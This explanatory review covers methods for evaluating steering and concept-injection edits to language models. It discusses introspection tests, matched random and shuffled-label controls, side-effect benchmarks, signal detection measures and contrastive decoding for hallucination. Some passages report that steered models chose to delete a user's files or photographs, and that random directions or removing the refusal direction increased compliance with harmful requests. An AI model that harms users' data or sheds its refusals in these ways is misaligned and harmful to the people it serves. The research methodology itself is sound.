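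In logits, injection also had about the same effect with filler text as with the explanation. vgel attributed most of the effect to the explanation's content because the final probability with filler was only 4.2%, but the explanation mainly made the model more likely to say "yes" before any injection. Both texts gave the vector far more tokens to act on than the short prompt did, which may be why the shifts were larger than with that prompt.

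A more serious weakness is the choice of control questions. vgel removed every question that the unsteered model answered "yes" with a probability above 1%. The injection question started at 0.757%, so this removed some of the controls with the closest starting probabilities. *Latent Introspection* later included questions that the model often gets wrong, and these shifted far more than the obvious ones. The injection question shifted even more than these when the prompt included the explanatory document, but it shifted less under several other prompts. The evidence for a targeted effect is therefore strong when the controls are obvious questions, but much weaker when they are questions the model is uncertain about.

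The same controls counted against another of the group's hypotheses. When the researchers injected a vector from a model that fine-tuning had made broadly harmful, the probability of "yes" rose by an average of 2.0 points on injection questions and 16.6 points on questions with no agreed answer, so they did not count this as detection.

### Recovering the concept

*Latent Introspection* also tested whether the model could identify the injected concept. It gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and converted activations near the end of the network into a probability for each number. The model could not improve its accuracy by favoring one number, because the order varied, or by tending to produce the concept's name, because the answer was a digit.

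The result depended on the prompt. At best, the choices carried 1.66 bits of mutual information about the injected concept. A change that ignored the concept would score zero, and choices that identified every concept perfectly would score 3.17. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised "yes" by only 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cautions that vectors of the same length can do different amounts of damage. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of injected pain states, matches its random vectors on impact instead of length.

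Performance varied greatly between concepts. Under the explanatory prompt, the model chose "programming" in 99.7% of trials with that vector, but also in 43% of all trials. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread", although the "cat" vector had produced the largest rise in "yes" in the blog post. The model could apparently respond to an injection without being able to identify the concept.

### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

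In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examined this gap in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts. Qwen detected up to 53.9% of the injections and Llama up to 31.7%, depending on the layer, and neither model claimed to detect a concept when none had been injected. But the models named the right concept in at most about 14% of trials at any layer.

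The models' wrong guesses were mostly unrelated to the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When the researchers stopped steering before the answer, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less often, especially after injections in later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then largely guess what it is, and that continued steering sometimes supplies the right word.

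The mismatch test in the blog post on 14 models supports the same conclusion. The models were asked about a specific concept while either that concept or a very different one was injected. If they had recognized the content, the matching concept should have produced a larger shift toward "yes". No model showed a statistically significant difference. This result rules out recognition of the concept in that test, but it doesn't show whether the models detected an unspecified disturbance or their answers just shifted in general.

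Lederman and Mahowald used more demanding controls to distinguish detection from lower certainty. Some questions kept the format of the injection prompt but asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into another model, or had given the model the feeling of having hands. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it said it felt that it had hands in 29% of trials, and it agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers Lederman and Mahowald selected, the injection question still produced more "yes" answers than any of these controls.

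They also looked at the probabilities inside the network on trials where the models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, a shift of 2.3 to 6.9 logits. On simple factual questions whose answer was "no", injection substantially lowered the ratio. Neither a constant push toward "yes" nor compression would raise the ratio on one kind of question and lower it on the other. This is some of the best evidence for a targeted effect in large models, although the absurd questions show that the models also tended to agree.

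Researchers disagree about whether detecting an unspecified disturbance counts as introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues that it can, provided that the report depends on the internal change and does not simply translate that change into an answer. According to the summary in *Latent Introspection*, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a separate process that represents the model's own state, and finds that models can't reliably tell an injection from a matched change to the input text. The disagreement is more about the definition of introspection than about the data. A response to any anomaly could be a targeted effect of injection and still not meet the stricter definition.

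### How injection overcomes a default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified "gate" features late in Gemma 3 27B that promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Many earlier features respond to particular injected vectors and suppress the gates. Resetting the strongest gates to their normal activity during an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Transferring the suppressed gate activity to a model without an injection raised claims of detection to as much as 25.1%.

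They also tested whether some vectors worked only because they pointed toward "yes". If a single direction determined the answer, reversing a successful vector should make it fail. For pairs of successfully detected concepts, they steered along the difference between the two vectors in each direction. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs.

This rules out a single "yes" direction, but not a loss of confidence. As an earlier section showed, a vector at right angles to the activation flattens the output equally whether it is added or subtracted. High detection rates, such as the 97% for "Trees", are harder to explain this way, because flattening alone can't raise "yes" above 50% when "no" starts out ahead. It is still unclear whether the gates are specific to injection. If they supply the default "No" to many kinds of question, suppressing them would produce the same kind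 of general shift seen in smaller models.

Macar and colleagues also removed the model's refusal direction, which raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. They interpret this as evidence that refusal training hides an existing ability. But the edit may have made the model more willing to say "yes" without making it any better at detecting injections. Adding 2.7 to the log odds of a "yes" would raise a detection rate of 10.8% to about 64% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% to about 7%. A false-positive rate of 0.5% could easily produce no false positives in a hundred trials.

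Training matters in either case. The base version of Gemma, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, reported detections in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training, the ability to detect injections first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two responses. Supervised fine-tuning on good responses alone did not produce it.

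### What each test can establish

For small models, the yes/no experiments do not show that the model detects injections. In Llama 3.1 8B, answers to the injection question shifted almost exactly as much as answers to factual questions, and in Mistral 22B the curves for the two kinds of question were very similar. The Llama model does carry some usable information about injections, because it could find the injected sentence, although only when the injection came early in the network. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is an intermediate case, with a clear effect compared with obvious questions but a doubtful one compared with uncertain questions.

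The evidence for large models is better but incomplete. Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B respond to injections in ways that a simple push toward "yes" does not explain, though they usually can't name the concept. For Claude, Lindsey's controls rule out a push strong enough to make the model agree with obvious falsehoods, but not a weaker one, and we can't tell from the published answer rates how far the logits moved. The difference between Claude and the small models may therefore come from how they were measured as well as from their size.

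| Test | What it can rule out | What could still explain a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting "yes" answers to unrelated questions | A push strong enough to flip those answers | A weaker push that affects only less certain questions |
| Comparing logit shifts | The same constant added to "yes" on every question | Compression, if the questions have different starting points |
| Inverting the questions | A push toward "yes" alone | Compression, unless control questions are inverted too |
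| Finding the injected sentence | A fixed preference for any number, or a temperature change | Extra attention to the disturbed text |
| Asking about a matching or different concept | A response that ignores the concept | Traces of the concept that persist without the model recognizing them as injected |
| Switching off steering before the answer | Direct effects of the vector on the answer | Lasting effects of the earlier disturbance |

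## Comparison edits and tests of off-target change

Several of the injection experiments used random vectors as a check, and this works for any edit. A developer makes a random edit as large as the real one, called a matched random perturbation, and measures the target behavior under both. If the random edit changes the behavior just as much, the content of the real edit doesn't explain its effect.

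Control questions test one edit on different questions, while comparison edits test different edits on the same question, so the two catch different mistakes. Suppose a steering vector adds 3 to the logit of "yes" on every question. Hardly any random vector would raise that logit as much, so the steering vector would beat nearly all of them, even though its effect is entirely global. Beating random vectors shows that the direction of an edit matters, but not that its effect is confined to the target.

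The number of random edits limits how strong the evidence can be. If k out of B random edits do at least as well as the real one, the usual p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 random edits, the p-value can't fall below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

Developers use four main kinds of comparison vector.

| Comparison vector | What it shares with the real one | Explanation it can rule out | What could still explain the real vector's advantage |
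|---|---|---|---|
| Random, of equal length | Length | Any vector of that length would do | The real vector moves the output further |
| Random, rescaled to move the output equally far | Size of the change in the output | Any disturbance that large would do | A global change that depends on direction, such as a push toward "yes" |
| Built from shuffled labels | Examples and method of construction | The style or format of the examples causes the effect | A global change tied to the labels, for instance if most positive examples say "yes" |
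| Built from a contrast without the target concept | A real concept, and often length | Any meaningful concept would do | Other differences between the two concepts |

### Length and effect on the output

Comparing a steering vector with a random vector of equal length is a weak test because activations vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. A steering vector is a difference between real activations, so it tends to lie in the directions with a lot of variation, which probably affect later layers more. A random vector spreads its length over thousands of directions, most of which may hardly affect the output.

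Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give a formula for the size of this mismatch. If v is a direction of length 1 and c is the steering strength, then for small edits

KL divergence ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the output responds to a small push in each direction. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 directions have a sensitivity of 10 and the other 990 have a sensitivity of 0.01. A steering vector within the sensitive ten has vᵀFv = 10. For a random vector the average is (10 × 10 + 990 × 0.01)/1,000 = 0.11. At equal length, the steering vector therefore changes the output 91 times as much in KL divergence, and a random vector would have to be about 9.5 times as long to match it.

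Matching the KL divergence at a fixed value κ removes this advantage. The change in a behavior score s is then roughly

√(2κ) × vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv),

where ∇s is the direction that raises the score fastest. The result no longer depends on how strongly the output responds to v in general, only on how much of that response goes toward the score.

The 2023 paper on activation addition used the simpler comparison. Turner and colleagues scaled a random vector to the length of their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector and found that it barely changed what GPT-2-XL wrote. They also measured how their weddings vector changed the log-probabilities of about 500,000 tokens of web text. The average changes for most tokens followed a bell curve, but the tokens that gained most were mainly about weddings. The tokens that lost most had no obvious theme and changed less. This second check is more informative about confidence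 because a general flattening of the probabilities would have raised unlikely words on every subject.

### What shuffled labels leave in place

To build a shuffled-label vector, a developer takes the same pairs of positive and negative examples, swaps the labels of each pair with probability one half, and averages the differences as before. This should remove the concept while keeping everything else about the construction the same, but Luo and colleagues found that much of the concept often remains.

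A vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, built by Contrastive Activation Addition, moved the logit difference between two answers by 4.23 on average. The comparison used 320 directions of each of three kinds, all rescaled to have nearly the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. One kind consisted of random combinations of the eight directions in which activations varied most.

| Comparison direction | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Directions that beat the real vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
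|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The extreme case shows why shuffling fails. If every pair had exactly the same difference d, each shuffled average would be some multiple of d, positive or negative. After rescaling, half of the shuffled vectors would be identical to the real one and nearly all the rest would be its exact reverse. Real pairs differ from one another, but they share a direction to some extent. The standard deviation of the cosine between shuffled and real vectors is approximately

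A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the direction of the real vector, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The formula gave 0.61 for this vector, and the measured value was 0.58. More pairs don't help, because they make the shuffled average shorter and the rescaling lengthens it again.

All four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had cosine similarities above 0.8 with it, so counting them as meaningless edits would make the real vector look less specific than it is. Luo and colleagues kept the failed result because they had fixed the test in advance. They recommend publishing the cosine similarities alongside the p-value.

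The purely random directions moved the score by +1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the real effect. If reversing an edit's direction reversed its effect, this average would be close to zero, because a random vector is as likely to point one way as the other. Most of the 1.12 must therefore come from a change that doesn't depend on the sign. Flattening is a plausible cause, because it can be equally strong in both directions.

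A developer can check the real vector for flattening by applying it in reverse. Here the reversed vector moved the score by −3.90. Half the sum of the two effects, 0.17, is the part that doesn't depend on the vector's sign, and half their difference, 4.07, is the part that reverses with it. Flattening therefore probably contributed little. But the effect of adding a constant to one answer would also reverse, so this test can't show that the vector's effect was targeted.

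Another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows why that matters. They wrote pairs of prompts about 64 facts, with the user wrong in one and right in the other, and scored two models in two ways. Steering against sycophancy raised the score in all four cases when the user was wrong. In three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right, as if the model had become more likely to contradict people in general. A comparison with random vectors wouldn't have revealed this. The written answers didn't show the same drop, at least for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Human raters found 17 percentage points more correct facts when the user was wrong and no loss when the user was right.

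Raj ran similar comparisons for 109 edits, with 20 comparison vectors of each kind per edit. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. No kind of comparison vector averaged more than 0.014 on any of the four models. However, some edits were meant to raise a behavior and others to lower it, and Raj counted only movement in the intended direction as a gain. If random vectors had raised every score by 0.05, the shift would have counted as +0.05 for edits meant to raise a behavior and −0.05 for edits meant to lower it, and the average would have hidden it.

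The edit-by-edit results avoid this problem. The real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length random vectors for 105 edits, of the KL-matched random vectors for 92, and of the shuffled vectors for 79. As the theory predicts, the KL-matched vectors, which disturb the output as much as the real one, are a harder test than the equal-length vectors.

### The injected pain study

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), Emilio Ferrara asked whether models can report an injected pain state. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, had found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Adding this direction made fine-tuned models choose actions such as deleting a user's photographs.

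Ferrara matched random directions to the pain direction by Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with midpoint m = (p + q)/2, this is

½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and can't exceed 1 bit. Doubling the temperature in the earlier four-token example gives a divergence of 0.06 bits. Ferrara measured the divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions on 16 tasks, then rescaled three random vectors until their average divergences were within 3% of the pain vector's. The rescaled vectors were between 0.94 and 1.31 times as long as the pain vector, so using vectors of equal length would have been a fair approximation in some cases and a poor one in others.

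The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model read a neutral task and wrote an answer while Ferrara added a vector to its activations. In a new turn, the model had to say whether anything had changed and choose among pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. Ferrara repeated this for 120 tasks, three wordings of the question and four strengths. The comparisons were:

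- no vector at all
- the three matched random directions
- sadness and fear directions as long as the pain direction
- the model's own altered answer, which it reread with no vector active

The last comparison shows how much the model could have worked out from the text alone.

The models almost never named the pain. The smaller models never did so in 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In the remaining combination, they named it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 for the text alone. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model named pain in none of 2,880 trials. However, a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy from the activations just before the report, so the activations contained the information. After some training, the models could also report it correctly on every new task.

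Ferrara then kept the vector active while the model gave its report. At the highest strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports, and in 38.3% of cases when it judged the tone of a neutral passage supposedly written by someone else. The vector had made Llama more likely to answer "pain" whatever the question. A control using random directions could not have revealed this, because the effect was specific to this vector but general across questions.

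The comparison vectors mattered more in a test of behavior. The smaller Qwen model chose between a button that did nothing and one described as relieving its pain but deleting all the user's files. It chose deletion in 3.5% of trials without steering and 48.0% with the pain vector. The rate was also 39.6% with the sadness vector and 35.6% with a random direction, so most of the rise was not specific to pain. With the fear vector, it stayed below 10%. The effect was much more specific to pain in the larger Qwen model when the alternative to deletion was turning on a desk lamp. That model deleted the user's photographs in 80.2% of trials with the pain vector, 29.2% with sadness and 22.5% with a random direction.

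Part of the effect was also a preference for whichever button the prompt described first. With the pain vector, the larger model deleted the files in 67.3% of trials when the delete button came first and 9.4% when it came second. Without steering, it never deleted them in either order. Averaging over both orders shows how this answer bias affects the total but does not remove it.

Ferrara matched the random directions to the pain vector on output only in the reporting experiments, where there was almost no effect to explain. In the button experiments, the random directions matched the pain vector only in length, so they may understate what an equally disruptive random direction would do. Random directions can also affect safety. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reports that random directions alone raised some models' compliance with harmful requests from 0% to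 between 1% and 13%.

### Broad suites of tests

A comparison edit shows what else could have changed the target behavior. Off-target tests measure the real edit's effects on other behavior, and researchers have built several large suites of these tests.

In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. They used 15 metrics, 11 of which measure side effects. The others measure how clearly the text expresses the target concept, whether the effect carries over to other languages, and how it depends on the training data. On the larger model, one of the strongest steering methods raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but worsened the side-effect scores by an average of 12% of their range. No steering method expressed the concept more than prompting without also causing more side effects. This held for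 at least 99.8% of random weightings of the 11 side-effect metrics, though the share fell as low as 89% when a few metrics dominated the weighting.

The suite's shuffled-label control is weak because it barely disturbed the text. On the smaller model, a vector built from the difference between average activations raised concept expression by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26, also on a scale from 0 to 2. The shuffled version changed these scores by 0.001 and 0.004. This comparison shows that the labels matter, but not what a meaningless edit would do if it were as disruptive as the real one.

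Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved MMLU scores. When they reversed some of the vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses, so the gains depended on the vector's direction and weren't a general benefit of small disturbances.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) instead looked for side effects close to the target. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight models had given a harmful answer. For each case, a language model wrote 19 variants of the harmful request, five harmless requests with the same structure, and five harmless requests that reused the harmful words. An edit that repairs the failure should make the model refuse the variants and answer the harmless requests.

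One study tested four steering methods on four models. With one method, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.07 percentage points on MMLU, but the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that it didn't refuse fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. The same method lowered a small Gemma model's scores by 0.52 points on MMLU and 22.0 points on the harmless requests. With the worst method, that Gemma model answered only 28.4% of them. MMLU could have missed even a general increase in refusals, because a multiple-choice test gives a model little opportunity to refuse. Since all the harmless requests resemble harmful ones, a developer would also need to test ordinary requests to find out how far the refusals spread.

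SteeringControl, a benchmark since renamed SteeringSafety, tests whether steering one safety-related behavior changes others. Yang and colleagues describe it as covering nine areas of safety. For example, it can detect that an edit to reduce bias has made a model more sycophantic. But even when many behaviors change, they may have one global cause.

To build behavior–capability frontiers, Raj chose for each behavior the steering strength with the largest effect among those that kept losses on three benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, allowing for sampling error. Raj then fixed the edit and tested it on new questions. The average behavioral gain was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones, but the edits stayed within the loss limits less reliably. Only 9 of 24 edits still had a clear effect and stayed within the 1-point limit, compared with 40 of 55 at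 3 points and 43 of 56 at 5 points.

The 3-point edits also caused damage that the three benchmarks didn't measure. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.63%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by 10.2 points. The fall in accuracy was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

### Which tests register a change in confidence

Most of these suites would not detect a pure change of temperature, because multiple-choice scores count only the top answer. Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its top token, would also produce identical text.

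| Test | Would a change of temperature show? | Would a constant push toward one answer show? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU in all three suites; also TruthfulQA and others in SteerScope) | No | Only if it changes the top answer |
| Greedy text (Raj's GSM8K test) | No | Only if it changes a top token |
| Likelihood of whole sentence endings (HellaSwag, one of Raj's three benchmarks) | Possibly | Possibly |
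| Text sampled at temperature 1 (SteerScope's fluency, mathematics and refusal tests) | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if large enough |
| Refusal of harmless neighbors (PatchBench) | Only if it changes whether the model refuses | Yes, for a readiness to refuse |
| Perplexity on ordinary text (Raj) | Usually | Usually |

HellaSwag is a less certain case because it compares the average log-probabilities of several endings, and a temperature change can alter which ending scores highest. SteeringControl mainly grades answers, so the distinction between top answers and sampled text also applies to it.

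Even when a test detects a change in confidence, its result may be misleading. Sharpening can raise a model's mathematics score when answers are sampled without improving its skill, as it did in the fine-tuning experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues. Flattening can even improve perplexity if the model was overconfident about the text.

In Raj's results, the GSM8K answers came from greedy decoding, so a change of output temperature can't explain the loss of accuracy. It could explain some of the rise in perplexity, but the reported scores don't show how much. The suites could measure such effects with little extra work. SteerScope already computes the logits of the candidate answers for its multiple-choice tests, and saving them with and without the edit would be enough to fit a temperature, plus a constant for each answer.

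## Answer bias and discrimination

An edit can raise a model's accuracy on a yes/no test in two ways. The model may get better at distinguishing cases that call for different answers (discrimination), or it may become more likely to give an answer it had been giving too rarely (a change in answer bias). Psychologists developed signal detection theory to measure the two separately in studies of perception, and it also works for language models.

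### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a test asks whether an object is in a picture. The hit rate, H, is the share of "yes" answers when the object is there, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share when it isn't. Signal detection theory assumes that each question provides some evidence for "yes", and that the answer is "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. If a model always gives its top answer, the evidence is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit, and the threshold is zero. Over many questions, the evidence follows one bell curve when the object is present and another when it is absent. The simplest version assumes that both curves have the same width.

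Let z be the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) = 1 and z(2.3%) = −2. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

The first number, d′, measures discrimination as the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. It is zero if the model can't tell the cases apart. The second, the criterion c, measures answer bias as the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the model leans toward "no", and a negative c means it leans toward "yes".

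The table shows a model with a d′ of 2 at three criteria, on a test where half the objects are present.

| c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% |

An edit that lowers the answer bias c by 1 raises accuracy by 10 points if c starts at 1 and reduces accuracy by 10 points if c starts at 0, even though discrimination is the same throughout.

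Adding a constant b to the logit of "yes" is a global change that moves both curves by b, so c falls by b divided by their standard deviation and d′ stays the same. The yes-bias in the concept-injection experiments was a change of this kind. Another global change, dividing all the logits by the same number, affects neither c nor d′ if the model always gives its top answer. If it samples its answers, a higher temperature adds random errors and lowers d′.

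### When the curves have different widths

If the curves differ in width, d′ can change when only the threshold moves. Plotting z(H) against z(F) for every threshold gives a straight line, whose slope s is the width of the "absent" curve divided by that of the "present" curve. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how well three small models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions and as low as 0.52, so equal width is a poor assumption for such data.

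It follows from the straight line that moving the threshold alone changes d′ by

−2 × (s − 1)/(s + 1) × (change in c).

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, provide a striking example. They trained the model Qwen3-8B to be readier to act, then tested it on questions about whether a problem contained enough information to solve. The criterion fell by 1.99 and d′ rose by 0.72, which looks like a large gain in discrimination. But the slope on this test was 1.42, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.69 from the threshold alone. (It does less well on some of their other tests, where the slope is closer to 1.)

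If the slope is known, a developer can replace d′ with

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F)),

which stays the same wherever the threshold is. If the logits are available, it is easier to compute the AUC, the probability that a random question calling for "yes" has a higher logit difference than a random question calling for "no". It is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect discrimination. Neither a constant nor a temperature changes the order of the questions, so neither changes the AUC. In the example from Dong and colleagues it fell by 0.012, so the model had not become any better at recognizing solvable problems.

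The AUC is a reliable comparison only if the developer scores the same answers before and after the edit. Cacioli had the models write new answers at each temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15, even as one model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly without any gain in knowledge, partly because the answers themselves had changed.

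### Contrastive decoding and the readiness to say "yes"

Models that take images as well as text sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, an error known as object hallucination. Contrastive decoding is a family of edits meant to reduce it without any training. The model processes the question twice, once normally and once with a degraded input, and the edit combines the two sets of logits:

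new logit = (1 + α) × normal logit − α × degraded logit.

Contrastive decoding is based on the idea that a model given a degraded picture relies on learned associations, such as forks appearing beside plates, and that subtracting the resulting logits removes the influence of those associations. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) adds noise to the picture. Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the picture that receive little attention. Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) leaves the picture unchanged and adds a misleading instruction.

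Support for these methods came mainly from POPE, a test with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which call for "yes". In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) measured both how often the seven-billion-parameter model LLaVA-v1.5 answered "yes" and how often it was right. The model always gave its most probable answer. For questions that call for "no", the missing object was chosen at random in the set based on the COCO photo collection. In the set based on the GQA collection, it was an object that often appears alongside what is in the picture.

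Because the correct answer to half the questions is "yes", the hit rate is the accuracy plus the share of "yes" answers minus 50%, and the false-alarm rate is the share of "yes" answers plus 50% minus the accuracy. The last four columns of the table follow from the published figures. The table also includes two sham methods that Yin and colleagues invented for comparison.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
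|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | None | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 | 0.19 |
| COCO, random | SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 80.2% | 4.4% | 2.55 | 0.43 |
| COCO, random | Sham: prompt asks for "yes" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% | 2.71 | 0.59 |
| COCO, random | Sham: close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.67 | 0.35 |
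| GQA, adversarial | None | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% | 1.77 | −0.15 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| GQA, adversarial | SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 87.7% | 27.9% | 1.75 | −0.29 |

Both methods pushed the model toward "yes" on both question sets. This raised accuracy on the COCO questions, where the model had said "no" too often, and lowered it on the GQA questions, where the model already leaned slightly toward "yes". Discrimination did not improve on either set. VCD was supposed to reduce how often the model reports objects that aren't there, but on the COCO questions it made the model nearly four times as likely to do so.

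The shift toward "yes" comes from the degraded run. With a noisy picture, the model missed objects and answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions. Its false-alarm rate was 1.5%, lower than with the clear picture, so the noise had not caused hallucinations that the method could subtract. Suppose the logit difference between "yes" and "no" is −1 with the clear picture and −4 with the noisy one. With α = 1, the new difference is 2 × (−1) − (−4) = +2, and the answer flips to "yes" because the model couldn't see the object through the noise.

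The sham methods have nothing to do with hallucination. One adds a sentence such as "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close, which lowers the threshold for answering "yes". That beat VCD on the COCO questions, with almost as many hits and far fewer false alarms. On a larger LLaVA model, the added sentence alone raised accuracy from 86.7% to 90.2%, compared with 89.2% for VCD.

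### The constraint on sampling

Yin and colleagues found that a constraint used in contrastive decoding was another cause of the many published gains that came from models that sampled their answers. Contrastive decoding can make absurd tokens likely, so its designers barred the model from choosing any token whose normal probability is less than β times that of the top token, with β usually set to 0.1.

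In one example, LLaVA gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The constraint removes "yes" because it falls below the 9.1% cutoff, so a model that would have been wrong about one time in eleven is now always right on this question. In general, the constraint removes any answer more than 2.3 logits below the top one. This turns sampling into greedy choice on questions where the model is fairly confident, even without any contrast.

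The next table gives the sampled results for the same model and COCO questions. Again, the last four columns follow from the first two.

| Sampled answers | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 83.6% | 39.8% | 73.4% | 6.2% | 2.16 | 0.46 |
| Constraint alone | 85.4% | 39.8% | 75.2% | 4.4% | 2.39 | 0.51 |
| VCD with the constraint | 87.8% | 46.4% | 84.2% | 8.6% | 2.37 | 0.18 |

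The constraint alone improves discrimination here as much as VCD appears to, by removing random errors. The rest of VCD's gain comes from a shift toward answering "yes". Greedy decoding scores 87.1% without any edit, so most of the 4.2-point gain over sampling doesn't require one.

Yin and colleagues slightly overstate the constraint's effect when they attribute nearly all of the sampled gains to it. On the GQA questions, averaged over three models and three sets, the constraint added 1.4 points and VCD added 2.0. Sharpening may explain some of the difference, since VCD's formula with α = 1 doubles the normal logits before the subtraction.

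### Does the adjustment depend on the object?

A method that suppresses hallucinations should shift answers away from "yes" more when the object is absent than when it is present. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on 9,000 POPE questions. They took the questions that LLaVA answered "yes", about 260 wrongly and 3,453 correctly, and ranked them by how far each method shifted the answer away from "yes".

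The AUC for separating hallucinations from correct answers was 0.691 for SID, 0.639 for ICD and 0.523 for VCD, a result indistinguishable from chance. An artificial adjustment built to target absent objects scored 0.885, so the test could have detected a selective method. VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further toward "yes".

Bendre and colleagues give SID's score too little credit. They dismiss it because SID pushed both groups toward "yes", by 1.61 logits for hallucinations and 3.11 for correct answers. But a push common to both groups only moves the criterion, and the 1.5-logit difference between them could improve discrimination. The difference could also be more sharpening, if SID adds most to answers that were already confident, as correct ones tend to be. The overall results favor sharpening, because the published accuracy and "yes" rates on all 9,000 questions imply a d′ of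 2.30 without SID and 2.23 with it.

They also replaced each method's adjustment with a single constant added to the logit difference on every question. The best constant raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, above VCD and ICD (both 85.0%) and SID (85.9%). A constant equal to VCD's average adjustment reached 86.5%, so the variation from question to question, which was supposed to help, lowered accuracy.

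There is some evidence on the other side. SID ended 0.4 points above greedy decoding. When LLaVA wrote captions, SID worked as intended, raising the logits of 58.7% of the real objects among the ten leading candidates at each step and lowering those of 61.2% of the hallucinated ones, but this was the only clear case among nine combinations of model and method. Greedy decoding also produced the fewest hallucinated objects in captions on all three models tested. For LLaVA, 50.0% of greedy captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 51.8% for SID and 57.2% for VCD.

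*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) tests a newer version of the method and reports higher POPE scores than both ordinary decoding and VCD, with sampled answers and β set to 0.1. The constraint could explain some of the gain over ordinary decoding, but not the gain over VCD, which has the same constraint. The paper also reports precision and recall, which are enough to calculate d′ and c on a balanced test, so readers can check whether discrimination improved.

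### Steering when a model acts

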